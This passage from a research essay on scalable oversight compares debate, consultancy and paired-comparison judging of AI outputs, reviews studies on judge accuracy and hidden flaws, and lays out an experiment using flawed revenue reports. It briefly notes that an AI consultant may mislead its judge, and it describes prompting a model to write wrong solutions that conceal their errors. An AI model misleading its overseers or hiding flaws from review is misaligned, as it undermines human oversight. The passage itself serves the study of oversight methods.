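Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed it without checking would have been just as accurate.

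Their second objection is that the baselines are too easy to beat. If the judge can't read the text, almost any help will improve on her own guesses. And if a consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who hears only the consultant.

They propose to measure how much better a model does by defending the truth. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the right answer after a model has defended it, and p₀ the probability she gives to the wrong answer after a model has defended that one. The agent score difference is

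log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero regardless of how often the model is right.

The same idea applies when a judge accepts or rejects outputs. An experimenter can subtract the share of flawed outputs the judge accepts from the share of sound outputs she accepts. A judge who accepts everything scores zero, whatever the base rate of flawed outputs.

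The researchers tried a version of their measure based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values, on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. When the judge read a single argument and could not ask questions, the score was 1.23. On this measure, a consultant who answered questions was worse than no help, perhaps because the exchange gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge.

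The test was small and used simple problems. The measure is also an average, so it can hide a rare failure that matters more than all the others. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining the worst scores as well. This is important when a single flaw is decisive, because a judge who catches 95% of flaws may still miss almost all of one kind, such as internal sales.

### The same items in both formats

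The most direct way to compare the formats is to give judges the same items in both. Eddie Landesberg did this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and also compared the two directly, with ties allowed. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and the direct comparisons in 3.9%. If a tie counts as half right, the separate scores agreed with the reference ratings 60.5% of the time, and the direct comparisons agreed with them 80.6% of the time.

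Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of the 3,662 tied pairs mentioned earlier. Its accuracy was 66.3% on pairs whose ratings were close and 94.1% on pairs whose ratings were far apart. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect.

The ratings measured general quality, though, and did not depend on whether one response contained a decisive flaw. A hidden flaw can be very harmful yet almost invisible, so it is unclear which of these accuracy figures would apply to it. Also, 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad response. The advantage of comparison was less consistent in a stricter test with four responses per question and a limited number of judgements.

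In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) studied the use of comparisons to train software agents that take many steps, such as one that learns to land a craft. Language models were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each separately, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. But early in training, most attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge's accuracy in comparing them was close to chance.

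Yu also gives an example of what comparisons leave out. Suppose one option always earns 0 points, while another earns 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the tenth time. The second option wins 90% of comparisons but loses 1.1 points on average. If the analyst's firm chose whichever of two AI systems more often wrote the better report, it could end up with the one that occasionally makes a disastrous error.

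Neither study tested hidden flaws. Recchia and colleagues came closer when they built a reference point for two of their datasets. They gave the model o3 a sound and a flawed solution to the same question, told it which was which, and asked for the first error. They then compared o3's result with the best score of a model that saw only the flawed solution.

| Dataset | Flawed solution alone, best model | Sound and flawed solutions together, o3 |
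|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69.1% | 78.5% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.4% | 90.5% |

The figures are the shares of flawed solutions for which the model named the recorded error. Seeing a correct solution alongside the flawed one seems to help a judge locate the flaw, but the improvements are modest and the margins of error overlap. o3 already knew which solution was flawed, so this was not a forced choice either. The model still failed to name the recorded error in more than a fifth of the science solutions, though some of those failures may reflect uncertainty about which error comes first. Still, the task was harder than Leike expected his planted-flaw experiment to be if the evaluator saw both versions.

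The experiments therefore bear on different parts of the argument.

| Experiment | What the judge receives | What decides the right answer | Tests a hidden flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY debates | Two short answers | Facts in a story | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | One program or grid | A computer's marking | Yes, without a rival |
| Recchia and colleagues | One solution, or a labelled pair | An expert's record of errors | Yes, in short solutions |
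| *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* | The same responses, separately and in pairs | Ratings of quality | No |
| Yu | The same outcomes, separately and in pairs | Which outcome is better | No |

None of these studies gave judges the same long outputs in both formats, each with one decisive flaw in a known place, and also varied the length. They therefore cannot show how a judge's work grows with length in either format.

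### How to compare the formats fairly

A fair test has to measure both the judge's work and her errors. An experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. For each task, prepare a sound output and an output with a single decisive flaw. Show them separately to some judges and as a pair to others, and never give a judge the same task twice.
2. Make a short and a long version of every output, with the same flaw in both.
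3. Use natural flaws in some tasks and planted flaws in others.
4. Include single outputs that are sound and pairs in which both outputs are flawed.
5. Ask the judge to point to the flaw whenever she rejects an output.
6. Record how long she takes.
7. Report false acceptance and false rejection separately for each format and length.

Longer outputs often deal with harder problems, so it is easy to confuse length with difficulty. The experimenter can avoid this by writing the long version first, then cutting sound parts that the flawed unit does not depend on to make the short version. A separate group of judges should see the flawed unit alone with its sources, to measure how often people recognise it when they don't have to search. This group should also see some of the sound units. If judges wrongly flag the sound units that appear only in the long version more often than the other sound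 units, the long version is harder as well as longer.

The reason for mixing natural and planted flaws is that judges may handle them differently. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers to the same problems by models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by two or more points on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the imitations. The other three models also did worse on the students' work. Two human graders never differed by two or more points on a sample of 50 student answers, so unclear grading rules don't explain the result. Mao and colleagues found that the errors in the imitations were more alike than the students' errors.

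This is indirect evidence for an experiment on AI outputs, where natural flaws are those a model makes without being asked. But it shows that a judge's accuracy on one source of errors may not carry over to another, so the experimenter should report results for natural and planted flaws separately before combining them.

A judge can also spot a planted flaw from clues other than the error itself. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had a model write wrong solutions and told it to match the format of the right ones, avoid simple arithmetic slips, and remove any wording that hinted at the mistake. They also told it to keep the wrong step in the text, because a missing step would look suspicious. When a judge compares two outputs, the experimenter should randomise their order.

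When both outputs in a pair are flawed, they should have the same flaw in some pairs and different flaws in others, because comparing two outputs can expose a flaw only if they don't share it. These pairs are informative only if the judge is allowed to reject both outputs.

Experimenters need to limit judges' time or penalize them for taking longer, or judges will differ in how long they are willing to look. Michael and colleagues had their judges state a probability for each option. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each additional round. For a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer, another round reduced the score by as much as lowering that probability to 87%. A fixed time limit is simpler, but the experimenter should still record when each judge finishes.

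### A possible experiment

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether comparing two revenue reports saves an analyst time, and how much of the saving depends on premise 5, that exactly one report is right. She prepares 120 tasks. For each, an AI system writes two reports in separate runs, so that they differ in wording and method as ordinary reports do. Experts then review and correct them so that report A has one decisive flaw and report B has none. Finally, she makes two altered copies of B, one with the same flaw as A and one with a different flaw.

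The long version of each report covers 20 subsidiaries in 80 units. The short version covers five of them, including the one with the flaw, in 20 units. Both include a subtotal for each subsidiary.

In half the tasks, the flaw in A is natural, and in the other half, an expert plants it. If each unit has a 0.5% chance of a decisive flaw, as in the earlier examples, about 27% of 80-unit reports contain exactly one. To find the 60 reports with natural flaws that she needs, the experts would have to review about 220, which would take about 300 hours at a minute per unit.

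Each task appears in six conditions:

| The judge sees | Her possible answers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| B | Accept or reject | Accept |
| A | Accept or reject | Reject |
| A and B | Choose one | B |
| A and B | Choose one or reject both | B |
| A and a copy of B with a different flaw | Choose one or reject both | Reject both |
| A and a copy of B with the same flaw | Choose one or reject both | Reject both |

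Using two lengths gives 12 cells. If every task appears once in each cell, the experiment needs 1,440 judgements, or 120 per cell. Twenty-four judges could make 60 each, five in every cell, without seeing any task twice. In the third condition, the judge knows that exactly one report is right. In the last three, she may reject both reports and does not know whether she should.

A judge may spend up to one minute per unit of a report, which gives her 20 minutes for the short version and 80 for the long one. The limit is the same whether she sees one report or two. The experiment takes at most 1,200 hours, or 50 per judge. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of human judging, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

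With 120 judgements in a cell, the margin of error for a percentage is at most nine points. If the true rates in two cells are 70% and 85%, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures hold only if all judgements are independent. Because the same tasks and judges recur across cells, the experimenter has to account for some judges being stricter and some flaws being harder to find. With model judges, the experimenter can count tokens instead of minutes and add longer reports or more tasks at little cost.

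Timing judges on both report lengths tests the central claim. A judge who accepts a sound report after a full check should need about four times as long for 80 units as for 20. If she is comparing two reports and can trace their conflict through the subtotals, the longer pair should take only a few more minutes than the shorter one. If she has to match every unit by hand, the longer pair will also take about four times as long, and comparison saves at most a fixed share of the work.

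The third and fourth conditions use the same pairs, so the time difference between them measures how much of the saving comes from premise 5. A judge who may reject both reports has to check the rest of the better one before accepting it. If she skips this check, she is as fast as in the forced choice, but she also accepts flawed reports in the last two conditions.
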